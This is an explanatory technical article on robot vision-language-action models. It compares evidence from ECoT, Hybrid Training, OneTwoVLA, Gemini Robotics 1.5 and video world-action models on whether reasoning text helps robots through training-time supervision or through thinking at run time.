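# Whether robot reasoning gains come from training-time supervision or inference-time thinking

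## How a robot policy reasons in text before it acts

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a program that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate". Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. Since 2024, some VLAs have also written a short text before acting, such as a plan, the next step or the positions of the objects in view. These VLAs often succeed at more tasks than those that go straight from image to movement, and researchers disagree about why. The improvement could come from learning to write about the scene during training or from writing about it while the robot works.

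### From images to motor commands

A policy, in robotics, is a rule for choosing actions. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, write it as a function π from which the robot draws an action *a*, given an instruction *ℓ* and an observation *o*:

*a* ~ π( · | *ℓ*, *o*)

The observation consists of camera images and sometimes the state of the robot's joints. The policy learns by imitating a person, who steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it predicts the movement the person made at each recorded moment.

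A language model outputs tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a VLA needs a way to turn tokens into movement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the approaches into discrete and continuous. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, uses the discrete approach. Each movement of its robot arm is described by seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA sorts each number into one of 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary. It then chooses a movement by predicting the next seven tokens, just as a language model predicts text.

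On the continuous route, a separate network produces the motor commands as real numbers. Most later systems follow the design of *$\pi_0$* (2024), which adds a second, smaller set of weights, called the action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. It outputs an action chunk, a run of consecutive movements that the robot can carry out before it runs the model again. In one set-up in *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026), the robot executes 16 movements at a time, which takes 0.8 seconds. The action expert computes a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into usable movements.

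The vision-language part of such a model is its backbone. For each piece of the image and each word of the instruction, the backbone computes a list of numbers that represents it. The action expert reads these lists through attention, the mechanism by which one position in a neural network's sequence draws on the others. In the models of Lu and colleagues, the two parts have separate weights but share this attention at every layer. The action expert has no other view of the scene, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out for two widely used models of this kind. If the backbone represents the mushroom and the pot badly, the action expert has no better information about them. Training the backbone on something other than movement can therefore change how the robot moves.

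### Embodied chain-of-thought

Language models solve many problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025; preprint July 2024), Zawalski, Chen and colleagues applied this to VLAs and called it embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT). Prompting alone worked much less well for VLAs than for language models, and they attributed this to the relatively simple examples VLAs train on. A plan in words was also not enough, because a robot has to connect the plan to what its camera shows and where its arm is.

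Zawalski and colleagues therefore trained OpenVLA to write two sorts of text before each action. The model first writes the task, the plan and the current subtask, to make it "think carefully", a phrase from their project page. It then writes the next movement, the gripper's position in the image and a labelled box around each object, to make it "look carefully". The trace below is an example for the instruction "place the mushroom in the pot". Its plan paraphrases a worked example from one of Chen and colleagues' labelling prompts; the other lines and all the coordinates are illustrative.

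| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Place the mushroom in the pot. |
| Plan | Go to the mushroom; pick it up; carry it over to the pot; let it drop in. |
| Subtask, with its reason | The gripper does not hold the mushroom yet, so: go to the mushroom. |
| Movement, with its reason | The mushroom is to the left of the gripper, so: move left. |
| Gripper position | [132, 74] |
| Objects | mushroom [60, 118, 84, 140]; pot [170, 96, 228, 150] |
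| Action | Seven action tokens |

Robot demonstrations come without any such commentary, and having people write it for every moment of every recording would be very expensive. Zawalski and colleagues had foundation models (large, general-purpose pretrained models) extract it from BridgeData V2, an existing collection of real-robot demonstrations. Chen and colleagues later built a similar pipeline for simulated tasks and documented the steps:

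1. The language model Llama 2 receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and breaks the instruction down into a plan.
2. Llama 2 then receives the plan together with the movements that the robot made, and returns the moment at which each subtask begins.
3. Molmo, a vision-language model, looks at the camera image and writes one sentence on why the current subtask is the right one. It does the same for the current movement.
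4. The simulator supplies the outlines of the objects and the gripper, from which the boxes and the gripper position follow.

The pipeline ran on 3,917 successful demonstrations and produced labels for roughly 90% of them. On a real robot, no simulator can supply the outlines, so other models have to estimate them from the image. The reasons in these labels are reconstructions. For example, after a person had moved the arm to the left, a model that saw the movement wrote a plausible reason for it. An ECoT policy therefore learns to imitate a second model's explanation of the demonstrator's movement, and the data doesn't include the demonstrator's actual thinking.

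Training itself hardly changes. The reasoning text *r* goes in front of the action tokens, and the model learns to predict the whole sequence one token at a time. In terms of probability, the policy now has two factors:

p(*r*, *a* | *ℓ*, *o*) = p(*r* | *ℓ*, *o*) · p(*a* | *ℓ*, *o*, *r*)

The first factor is the probability of the text given the instruction and the image. The second is the probability of the action given the instruction, the image and the text. At run time, when the trained robot is acting, an ECoT policy first writes *r*, then uses it to compute *a*, and the robot executes *a*. The cycle then repeats with a new image. The text can be a few hundred tokens long, compared with seven for the action, and writing it slows the robot considerably. By contrast, in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a successor of π0, the model predicts subtasks less often than it generates actions.

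Zawalski and colleagues tested their policy, ECoT, on 14 tasks with a real arm, in more than 300 trials per policy. The tasks included unfamiliar objects, spatial relations ("put the rightmost object on the middle object") and indirect instructions ("put the edible object in the bowl"). ECoT raised the success rate by 28 percentage points over OpenVLA, then the strongest open-source VLA, without any new robot demonstrations. It also let people correct the robot in ordinary language. Newer policies have long overtaken OpenVLA, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of performance, but the gain still needs an explanation and does not look like a fluke. In later real-robot trials, with both policies trained on the same demonstrations, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 77.5% for ECoT and 50.5% for a standard VLA, a gap of 27 points. The two papers share several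 authors and the same kind of robot station, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

### Two routes from text to action

A user can often get a language model to write a chain of thought by asking for one, without further training. Any benefit then has to come from the text the model writes at inference time. But Chen and colleagues observe that prompting alone does not usually elicit reasoning from a VLA, so developers have to train the model to produce it. Every VLA that writes before it acts has therefore received an extra training signal, and the 28 points could come from that training or from the text written at inference time.

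One way that reasoning text can improve actions is through training. To predict the line "mushroom [60, 118, 84, 140]" from an image, the backbone must locate the mushroom, so training strengthens the internal features that encode its location. The model uses the same backbone to produce actions, so those features can improve the actions even if the model never writes the line again. This kind of objective, which shapes the representation during training but isn't needed in the finished system, is called an auxiliary loss. In the formula above, this route is the effect of learning the first factor, p(*r* | *ℓ*, *o*), on the weights that the whole model shares.

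The other route is for the text itself to help at run time. Once the policy has written "move left", the action computation can use those words and has less to work out. The gain would then come from including *r* in the second factor, p(*a* | *ℓ*, *o*, *r*). Lu and colleagues point out that the text adds no new information about the scene, because the policy produces it from the same images and instruction that the action computation already receives. The text does add computation, which could still help a good deal, just as a long multiplication is easier on paper than in the head even though the paper adds no information to the problem.

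Text can also serve as memory on long tasks. A robot that has to press a button four times can use a list of completed subtasks to track how many presses it has made, which it can't tell from the current image. Lu and colleagues treat this as a separate role because text from earlier moments holds information that the current image lacks.

### Three policies and two subtractions

ECoT differs from OpenVLA both in training on reasoning text and in generating it at inference time, so comparing the two policies cannot show how much each difference contributes. Separating the effects requires a third policy that learns to predict the reasoning text but does not condition its actions on it.

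| Policy | Learns to predict the reasoning text | Action reads the text at run time |
|---|---|---|
| No-reasoning policy | no | no |
| Supervision-only policy | yes | no |
| Explicit-reasoning policy | yes | yes |

With the success rate of each policy written as *S*, two subtractions follow:

*S*(supervision-only) − *S*(no-reasoning) = the gain from learning to produce the text

*S*(explicit-reasoning) − *S*(supervision-only) = the gain from reading the text at run time

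The two differences add up to the total gain. Suppose a no-reasoning policy succeeds in 50% of trials and an explicit-reasoning policy in 78%. If a supervision-only policy succeeded in 75%, 25 of the 28 points would come from training. If it succeeded in only 53%, training would account for 3 points and reading the reasoning text for the other 25.

The arithmetic is only as reliable as the match between the policies, which should share an architecture, demonstrations, reasoning labels and training budget. Published comparisons vary widely in how well they meet this standard. Lu and colleagues come close. Their supervision-only and explicit-reasoning policies train on identical sequences with the same loss and optimizer, and differ in a single setting of the attention mask, the table that determines which positions in the sequence can use information from which others. The mask lets the action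 expert use the reasoning tokens in the explicit-reasoning policy and prevents it from doing so in the supervision-only policy.

Other researchers build the middle policy differently. Some train the model on reasoning text first and on actions afterwards. Others use reasoning dropout, which omits the text from a random share of the training examples so that the policy can also act without writing it. Still others take a policy that has always read its own text and switch the text off. A policy that learned to rely on its text may then fail only because it has never practiced acting without it, in which case the second subtraction would overstate the value of reading.

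The second subtraction measures how much reading reasoning text helps a backbone that has already learned from such text. It is harder to measure how much reading would help a backbone that hasn't, because a policy that never learned to write reasoning text can't supply its own, and the text would have to come from another source.

### The tests

Most of the experiments use one of four tests. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop and kitchen tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Researchers use either its four suites of ten tasks or a larger set of 90 called LIBERO-90. Lu and colleagues find that scores on the four suites are already close to the maximum. Researchers use LIBERO-Plus to test policies trained on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations in 10,030 altered cases, which cover seven kinds of change, such as a different starting position for the robot. BridgeData V2 is a set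 of real demonstrations with a small robot arm called the WidowX. Researchers who train on it usually evaluate on a physical copy of the same station, with one fixed camera. VLABench is a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks whose instructions often require common knowledge or several steps of planning.

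## The case that learning to reason is what helps

Some researchers think a robot policy gets most of the benefit of its reasoning text during training. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, hypothesize that predicting the text, and predicting actions from it, teaches the model things it can later use without generating any text. Lu and colleagues say more bluntly that learning to generate the reasoning "is enough". If so, developers can keep the benefit and avoid the delay of generating the text when the policy runs. In the policies that Lu and colleagues trained for LIBERO and for a driving benchmark, that step took 53% to 70% of the time between receiving an image and having an action ready.

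### What the labels teach

*Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) points out that an ordinary demonstration pairs a whole recording with a single instruction, and that nothing links the parts of the instruction to the parts of the movement. Given "place the mushroom in the pot" and ten seconds of arm motion, a model has to learn that the early motion depends on where the mushroom is and the later motion on where the pot is. It may instead learn to rely on something else that happens to predict the movement in the training data, such as the arm's usual path across the table.

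At each moment, reasoning labels identify the relevant object, its position and the step the robot has reached. Once the backbone encodes those facts, the action computation can use them directly, so on this view writing them out at inference time is redundant.

Some developers have built this assumption into their models. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* adds a small network during training that pulls the model's internal representation of each action toward a numerical encoding of a sentence about the current phase of the task. The extra network is removed after training, so the robot runs the original model at its original speed. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) describes ZR-0, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that learns to write ECoT text from about 1,000 hours of recordings. Its action expert receives only the features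 of the input prompt, so at run time ZR-0 skips the text and produces an action chunk in about 100 milliseconds. ZR-0 does well on LIBERO, scoring 97.8%, but Lu and colleagues note that it has no counterpart that reads its own reasoning, so we can't tell from the score whether reading would have added anything. They list several other models that train on reasoning text and run without it, including ECoT-Lite and ERVLA.

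### The information argument

The most general argument for this view builds on Lu and colleagues' point that a policy's own text adds computation but no information. Let *c* stand for everything the policy receives at one moment, and let *a*\* be the correct action. The policy draws its text *r* from p(*r* | *c*). For someone who already knows *c* and the model's weights, the only new thing in *r* is the luck of the draw, so

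I(*a*\*; *r* | *c*) = 0

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning *r* reduces uncertainty about *a*\* once *c* is known.

Training labels are different, because the annotator has seen more than *c*. In one of the simulators that Mazzaglia and colleagues used, a program wrote labels such as "left" or "up" by comparing the gripper's current position with its position at the end of the subtask, which the policy can't see. Some of this information is already in the demonstrations, since they include the later movements. But ordinary training only teaches the model to predict the next movement or short run of movements, while the label shows where the arm is heading.

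How much can such labels be worth? Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, answer this for an idealized learner that picks one rule out of a set of candidates. In standard theory, the number of examples it needs to get its error rate below ε grows as *d*/ε, where *d* measures the size of the set. The reason is simple: a rule that errs on 1% of inputs gives itself away only about once in a hundred examples. If the examples also show the intermediate steps, a bad rule can give itself away through its steps as well. Altabaa and colleagues define the chain-of-thought information as

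I_CoT(ε) = the smallest value of −log P(*h* gives the correct output and the correct steps)

where *h* ranges over all the rules whose output is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples then grows as *d*/I_CoT(ε). Take ε = 1%, and suppose that every such rule gets both the output and the steps right on at most half of the inputs. I_CoT is then at least 0.69, compared with 0.01 for ε, and the learner needs roughly 70 times fewer examples. At test time only the output counts, which fits the robot case, where nobody grades the prose.

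The theorem doesn't automatically apply to a VLA. It assumes that one rule produces both the steps and the output, so evidence against the steps is also evidence against the output. A neural network can learn the two separately. It could learn to locate the mushroom when asked for a bounding box, yet still follow the arm's usual path when asked for a movement. Other models also reconstruct the robot labels, and some labels are wrong. Experiments therefore need to measure whether the labels improve the actions.

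Reasoning that adds no information may still help, because the extra computation may matter. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, studied parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones among *k* particular bits of a longer string is odd. Written steps cut the number of examples needed to learn parity from exponential in the length of the string to polynomial. Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer can keep this advantage while training gradually removes the steps, until it answers without any. The network in their proof has log₂ *k* layers, or four for 16 bits, because it has to do internally the work once done in text. Deciding to move left probably fits easily within a network's layers, but a long plan with many dependencies may not.

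The argument has a firmer limit on tasks that need memory, such as counting button presses, because it covers only the action that immediately follows the text, not later actions that use the text as a record. Lu and colleagues accept this limit. On such tasks their policy still writes each subtask, but while the arm is moving, so only later actions depend on the text.

### Hybrid Training

Mazzaglia and colleagues, most of them at Qualcomm AI Research, tested this view with a method called Hybrid Training (HyT). They borrow the term "skilled intuition" from psychology, where it describes how an experienced chess player or nurse recognizes familiar cues and acts on them without the deliberation a beginner needs. They hypothesize that a VLA trained on reasoning text could likewise learn to recognize the patterns the text describes and act on them directly.

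A HyT policy is a single network with three modes, and a short tag in the prompt selects the mode.

| Mode | The model receives | The model produces | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Instruction and image | Action | 0.25 |
| Think | Instruction and image | Reasoning text, then action | 0.5 |
| Follow | Image and reasoning text supplied from outside | Action | 0.25 |

The training loss is a weighted sum:

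L = 0.25 · L_act + 0.5 · L_think + 0.25 · L_follow

Each term measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct output in that mode. Mazzaglia and colleagues draw one mode at random for each example, using the weights as probabilities, because computing all three terms every time would fill each training batch with copies of the same texts and movements. On the robot, the policy runs in act mode by default and is as fast as an ordinary VLA.

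Act mode serves as the supervision-only policy, but not a pure one, because the model computes its action from reasoning text in three quarters of the training samples. Comparing act mode with an ordinary VLA therefore measures the combined gain from predicting the text and from practice in using it. Mazzaglia and colleagues hypothesize that both contribute.

The most informative HyT experiment uses ClevrSkills, a simulated benchmark in which an arm with a suction gripper places objects beside or on top of one another and builds towers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on nine tasks, with 300, 750, 1,500 or 3,000 demonstrations, and compared HyT with an ordinary VLA, an ECoT-style policy and a hierarchical pair of models in which one instructs the other. HyT beat the ordinary VLA at every dataset size and generally beat the other two. The ECoT-style policy came second throughout,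 but ran at a third of the speed.

The size of the gain depended on the amount of training data and the difficulty of the task. With 300 demonstrations, HyT was far ahead of the ordinary VLA on easy and hard tasks alike. With 3,000, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points on easy and medium tasks and stayed at about 9 on hard ones. This roughly fits the information argument, since extra information per example should matter most when examples are few relative to the difficulty of the task. A further test that varied the sampling weights is also consistent with it, because the samples that trained the model to write its own reasoning were particularly important with 300 demonstrations.

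On three of the hardest tasks, Mazzaglia and colleagues also ran the same trained policy in think mode. It did about as well as in act mode, so reading its own text helped little or not at all. This suggests that HyT's lead over the ECoT-style policy comes from its mixture of training samples rather than from skipping the text at run time. They then replaced the policy's text, during movements, with text from the simulator's own solver, which has access to the correct next step. This could raise success, both for HyT and for the other policies that read text. The policy can evidently use text that adds new information, which its own text apparently didn't.

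In the other experiments, the matched baselines never saw reasoning text, so these comparisons can show whether training on it helps, but not whether reading it before acting does. On LIBERO, HyT averaged 93.7% and the same model without reasoning labels averaged 92.1%. (HyT's four suite scores average 94.2%, so the exact margin is uncertain.) The gain came from two of the four suites, one with varied goals and one with long tasks, where HyT was nearly 5 points ahead. Both policies started from a vision-language model that had never seen robot data. Mazzaglia and colleagues also list LIBERO scores for other published VLAs, some of which reason before acting, but those models differ from HyT in many other ways.

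When Mazzaglia and colleagues started instead from OpenVLA, which had already been trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations, the difference vanished and both policies reached about 95.3%. They suggest that reasoning labels compensate for missing robot data, so a model with plenty of that data gains nothing from them. They also note that both policies scored close to the benchmark's maximum, which would hide any difference between them.

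Their real-robot trials favor the second explanation, at least in part, because they also started from OpenVLA and did show a gap. After further training on 320 demonstrations, HyT succeeded in 63% of trials and OpenVLA in 41%. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or placements, the figures were 54% and 29%. Each overall figure has a standard error of 7 points, so the 22-point gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference. Results on single tasks vary widely. For example, HyT went from 0% to 100% at putting a mushroom in a brown bag and from 40% to 20% at putting a rubber duck in a green bowl. The direction of the overall effect is believable, but its size is not well established.

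Mazzaglia and colleagues tested their hypothesis only on moving and stacking objects and opening drawers. They expect that tasks requiring memory or advanced reasoning would still benefit from reasoning at run time, but they left those tasks to later work.

*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a less favorable result on ordinary manipulation. Its policy reasons in internal vectors instead of words. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, the policy succeeded in 55.2% of trials without reasoning supervision, 61.4% with supervision but with reasoning switched off at run time, and 68.7% with both supervision and run-time reasoning. Supervision thus accounts for 6.2 points of the gain and run-time reasoning for 7.3. The second figure may be too high if the policy was rarely trained to act without reasoning; HyT is trained to do so in a quarter of its samples. Even so, the result counts against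 the strong claim that only learning to reason helps.

### Precedents in language models and video

Language-model researchers had asked the same question a few years earlier. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li et al., 2023) trained small models on rationales that a much larger model had written for its answers. For a question about carpeting a room, for example, the rationale includes the formula for area, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to infer. A prefix on the input determines whether the small model produces the answer or the rationale, and the training loss adds a weighted rationale term to the answer term. In use, the model gives only the answer. On one dataset, this method beat ordinary training on the full dataset while using only 12.5% of the examples.

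Making the small model write the rationale before the answer helped much less and sometimes hurt. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) likewise found that small models learn more from a rationale placed after the answer than from one placed before it. A rationale that comes after the answer can't help the model compute it, so any benefit must come through training. This is very clean evidence for the training route, although small models may also write poor rationales and be misled by them.

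In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to train a model to reason internally rather than in text. They first trained it to write out its steps, then deleted the steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, and kept training until the model answered directly. Their method is simpler than the one in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which trained one network to imitate the internal states of another that reasons in text.

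The closest precedent in robotics comes from world-action models, which predict video of what will happen next and choose actions to match. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns to predict video during training but never generates it on the robot. The paper compares this model with two versions that do generate the video and one that never learned to predict it. The table shows these results beside those from language models, as percentages of tasks solved or questions answered correctly.

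| Source | Task | No reasoning or video | In training only | In training and at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Judging whether one text follows from another (ANLI), T5 model | 43.6 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| Deng and colleagues | Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Deng and colleagues | School math problems, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| Deng and colleagues | School math problems, Phi-3 | 28 | 31 | 74 |
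| Yuan and colleagues | Two-armed manipulation (RoboTwin) | 83.8 | 91.8 | 90.6 and 91.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | LIBERO | 93.5 | 97.6 | 98.5 and 98.0 |

Internalized reasoning works best in multiplication, where the model keeps nearly all of the gain and answers 11 times faster. Even there, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps for eleven-digit numbers. The results are much weaker in school math, where Mistral keeps 13 of the 30 points that written reasoning adds and Phi-3 keeps 3 of 46. The language-model results therefore support training-time supervision, but they don't show that it can always replace written reasoning.

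The video results look more like HyT's. Training on video adds 8 points on RoboTwin, while generating video at run time adds nothing there and at most a point on LIBERO. On a real towel-folding task, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly by improving the model's representations during training.

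Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found in *iWAM* that this conclusion does not hold on unfamiliar tasks. They trained a Fast-WAM-style policy, which skips video generation, and a policy that generates video first. Both used the same 5-billion-parameter video model and action experts of the same size. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the two scored about a percentage point apart. The researchers then trained both on DROID, a large and varied set of real demonstrations, and tested them on tasks and scenes it did not include. In simulation, the policy that skips video succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the one that generates it in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. The gap was much smaller on altered LIBERO tasks, at 44.5% against 51.6% when the video model and the policy were trained together.

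This is a serious problem for using the information argument to predict no benefit at run time. Generated video, like self-written text, depends only on the current context, the weights and some random noise, so it adds no information in the sense defined above. Yet on DROID it accounted for most of the difference between failure and success. Kapoor and colleagues' explanation is that the video model can predict plausible futures in scenes it has never seen, but an action expert that reads only features of the current image does not use that ability. Their method, iWAM, recovers most of the lost performance with a single pass through the video model. It never produces a finished video, but it still has to compute something about a possible future while the robot is running.

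Findings about video may not apply to text, because a sentence such as "move left" contains far less detail than a predicted scene. But most of the evidence that reasoning text is dispensable comes from tasks close to the training data, where Fast-WAM also appeared to do well. HyT's real-robot trials did include unfamiliar objects, but none of the policies tested wrote out their reasoning before acting.

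## The case that robots gain from thinking before they act

Few researchers who favor run-time reasoning think a robot should write a paragraph before every movement. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) calls this wasteful on trivial tasks and reserves reasoning for when an estimate of the task's complexity calls for it. Even Mazzaglia and colleagues expect run-time reasoning to help on some tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how many tasks need it. The video-skipping policy's failures on unfamiliar tasks suggest that more tasks may need it than LIBERO scores imply.

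Supporters give four main reasons for having a robot write out its reasoning before it acts. Writing gives the network more computation, and stating the correct subtask makes the next movement easier to predict. A person can also read the text and correct it. Developers can lengthen the reasoning or improve it by trial and error on hard or new tasks.

### Reasoning only when needed

In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) extended π0 into a policy that writes text only at certain moments. The model begins each cycle by predicting one of two special tokens, which starts either a passage of text or an action chunk. A passage describes the scene, lists the steps of the plan, summarizes what the robot has done and names the next step. The robot pauses for two or three seconds while the model writes a passage, but the passage stays in the model's input until the model writes a new one,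 so it can guide many movements. On a cooking task, OneTwoVLA took about as long in total as π0, which never pauses to write.

The model learns when to reason by training on labeled demonstrations. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose Google model, to find the moments just after each subtask ended, and trained the policy to reason at those moments. They also added recordings in which the robot recovers from a mistake or a person interrupts it. The rule for when to reason is thus the researchers' own guess, and they expect that finding a better one will take reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the results of its own attempts.

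Lin and colleagues tested OneTwoVLA on a real robot arm that scrambled eggs with tomato, cooked hotpot and mixed cocktails, with 20 trials per task. It succeeded in 87% of trials, 30 percentage points more than π0. It also beat a two-model system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote commands for a version of π0 to carry out, by 24 points. Without a record of its progress, π0 sometimes lost track of which step it was on and repeated actions such as picking up beef.

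OneTwoVLA's 30-point lead over π0 is too large to be chance, but it could come from learning to write reasoning text during training, from reading that text at inference, or from having a memory. Lin and colleagues trained π0 on the same demonstrations, but as a policy that does not reason, so it apparently never learned to write the text. OneTwoVLA also receives the camera images from the last time it reasoned and its own summary of earlier steps.

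In another experiment, the robot had to pick one of four objects from a description, such as its position or its use. OneTwoVLA succeeded in 78% of 40 trials and π0 in 5%. Grabbing an object at random would do better than 5%, so π0 had evidently failed to learn the task. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning helps a competent policy. With unfamiliar objects and rooms, OneTwoVLA reached only 8%, even though it still wrote out its reasoning before acting. Its score rose to 73% after Lin and colleagues added 16,000 synthetic images with written instructions and reasoning to its training data, so the quality of its reasoning at run time depended on what it had learned in training.

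### More computation before each movement

A transformer computes each output by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A network with 30 layers therefore has about 30 rounds of computation to work out a movement, however hard the problem is. Writing text before acting loosens this limit because each token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next computation can build on a result that took all 30 layers to produce. With *L* layers and *T* tokens of text, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from *L* to about *L*(*T* + 1). For 30 layers and 100 tokens, that is about 3,000 steps instead of 30.

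In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) mention that written reasoning helps language models partly by increasing their expressivity, the range of functions they can compute.

It is less clear how often a robot's network needs more layers than it has. Most manipulation plans are short compared with Huang and colleagues' parity problems. If a person asks for a plate that has fruit lying on it, the robot has to work out that it must first remove the fruit, which is a chain of two steps. The action expert in models like π0 also refines its output over several rounds, so it already has some extra computation for the details of a movement. But the backbone still gets only one pass to understand the scene and plan.

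*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, provides the clearest evidence that robots' models can benefit from extra computation. It describes a VLA and a larger model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which plans and answers questions about the physical world but does not move the robot. Google DeepMind tested the larger model on 15 benchmarks with different limits on how many tokens it could use for thinking. Its scores rose with the limit, more for questions about images and videos than for pointing at objects. The weights were the same at every limit, so training alone cannot explain the improvement.

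However, these benchmarks don't measure movement, and scores improved less on pointing, which is closer to what a robot arm needs. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the same training in physical reasoning, stayed relatively flat as it thought for longer, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

If computation were all that mattered, meaningless filler might help as much as sensible text. Chen and colleagues tested this on robot policies using "thinking tokens". Their test covers only part of the argument, because filler lets the network do more computation in parallel but doesn't carry intermediate results back to the first layer.

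### Predicting the movement from a correct subtask

Suppose the instruction is "clear the table" and three cups are on it. In the demonstrations, people started with different cups, so the same scene can lead to three quite different movements. A policy that acts directly has to learn all three at once. In terms of the earlier formula, it must learn the sum

p(*a* | *ℓ*, *o*) = Σ p(*r* | *ℓ*, *o*) · p(*a* | *ℓ*, *o*, *r*)

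over every subtask *r* that it might pursue. If the policy first writes "pick up the blue cup", it needs only one term of the sum, and most of the ambiguity is gone. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, add that the first factor is cheap to learn, because the backbone already knows a great deal about language and images before it sees any robot data.

The benefit depends on the subtask being correct. Let *q* be the share of cases in which it is, and let the robot succeed with probability *s*₁ after a correct subtask and *s*₀ after a wrong one. Its success rate is then

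*q* · *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *s*₀

Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of trials when it reads correct subtasks (*s*₁) and 10% when it reads wrong ones (*s*₀). If it could succeed in 75% of trials without any text, reading helps only when the share of correct subtasks (*q*) is above about 87%. If the task is so hard that the policy would succeed in only 40% of trials without text, the threshold drops to 40%. On a real task, *q* and *s*₁ would probably fall too as the difficulty rose, but this invented example shows how text of the same quality could help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones.

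Google DeepMind tested the idea with the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. With thinking on, the model writes the next step, and often a description of the motion such as "left arm moves forward", before acting. The researchers compared thinking on and off in multi-step tasks such as sorting clothes by color. They alternated between policies on the same real robot to reduce the effect of differences in equipment and lighting. They also gave partial credit for progress. They report a "sizable improvement" with thinking on and, much like the explanation above, attribute it to translating a long instruction into short steps and then each step into movement, which they say is more reliable than doing both at once.

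Both policies appear to be the same model, with thinking enabled or disabled at inference. If so, the policy without thinking had also learned from the thinking text, and the improvement comes from thinking at inference. This would make the comparison some of the best evidence on real robots that such thinking helps. However, in describing the comparison, Google DeepMind does not explain how the model learned to act without thinking. If it had little practice at that, some of the gap would come from running the model in an unfamiliar way.

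Another experiment in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* kept the VLA and changed the planner that gave it instructions. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the planner reduced subtask failures from 44.5% to 22%, and failures caused by bad planning from 25.5% to 9%. Better instructions at run time clearly improved the robot's behavior, since the VLA's training was the same in both cases. But the planner was a larger model that could search the web, so its instructions contained information that the VLA did not have. When the VLA worked alone and wrote its own thoughts, its progress score on these long tasks was at most 44%, compared with nearly 80% on many of them with the better planner.

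#### Selecting text that predicts the action

If text helps because it makes the action easier to predict, developers should train on the text that does this best. Ganai and colleagues developed a method for finding it, called R&B-EnCoRe, which needs neither human ratings nor trials on a robot:

1. A foundation model writes several kinds of reasoning for each demonstration, and the researchers leave out a random selection of them.
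2. They train one model to do two jobs. In the first, it sees the scene and predicts the reasoning and then the action. In the second, it sees the scene and the action and predicts the reasoning.
3. The model does the second job several times for each demonstration, which yields several candidate texts.
4. Each candidate receives a weight, and the researchers draw one candidate at random in proportion to the weights.
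5. They train a new policy on the texts they have drawn.

With *c* for the instruction and image, the weight is

*w*(*r*) = p(*r* | *c*) · p(*a* | *c*, *r*) / q(*r* | *c*, *a*)

Here p is the model's probability in the first job and q is its probability in the second. A text scores well if it makes the demonstrator's action likely and if the robot could plausibly have written it before knowing the action. Dividing by q corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. Ganai and colleagues prove that, on average, the weights are higher for the kinds of text that bring the predicted actions closer to the demonstrator's.

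In a test on LIBERO-90, a model with 1 billion parameters performed slightly better with the selected text than with the full set, which was twice as long.

| Reasoning on LIBERO-90 | Success rate | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 10 |
| Random selection | 76.5% | 257 |
| All seven kinds | 78.6% | 257 |
| Selected by R&B-EnCoRe | 79.5% | 129 |

In a separate test where the only reasoning was a list of objects, the policy scored 76.1% when it listed everything in view, practically the same as with no reasoning, and 80.3% when it listed only selected objects. Text at run time can evidently distract as well as help, which fits the moderate view. But the policy without reasoning had never trained on reasoning text, so neither comparison shows whether the improvement came from training on the text or from using it at run time.

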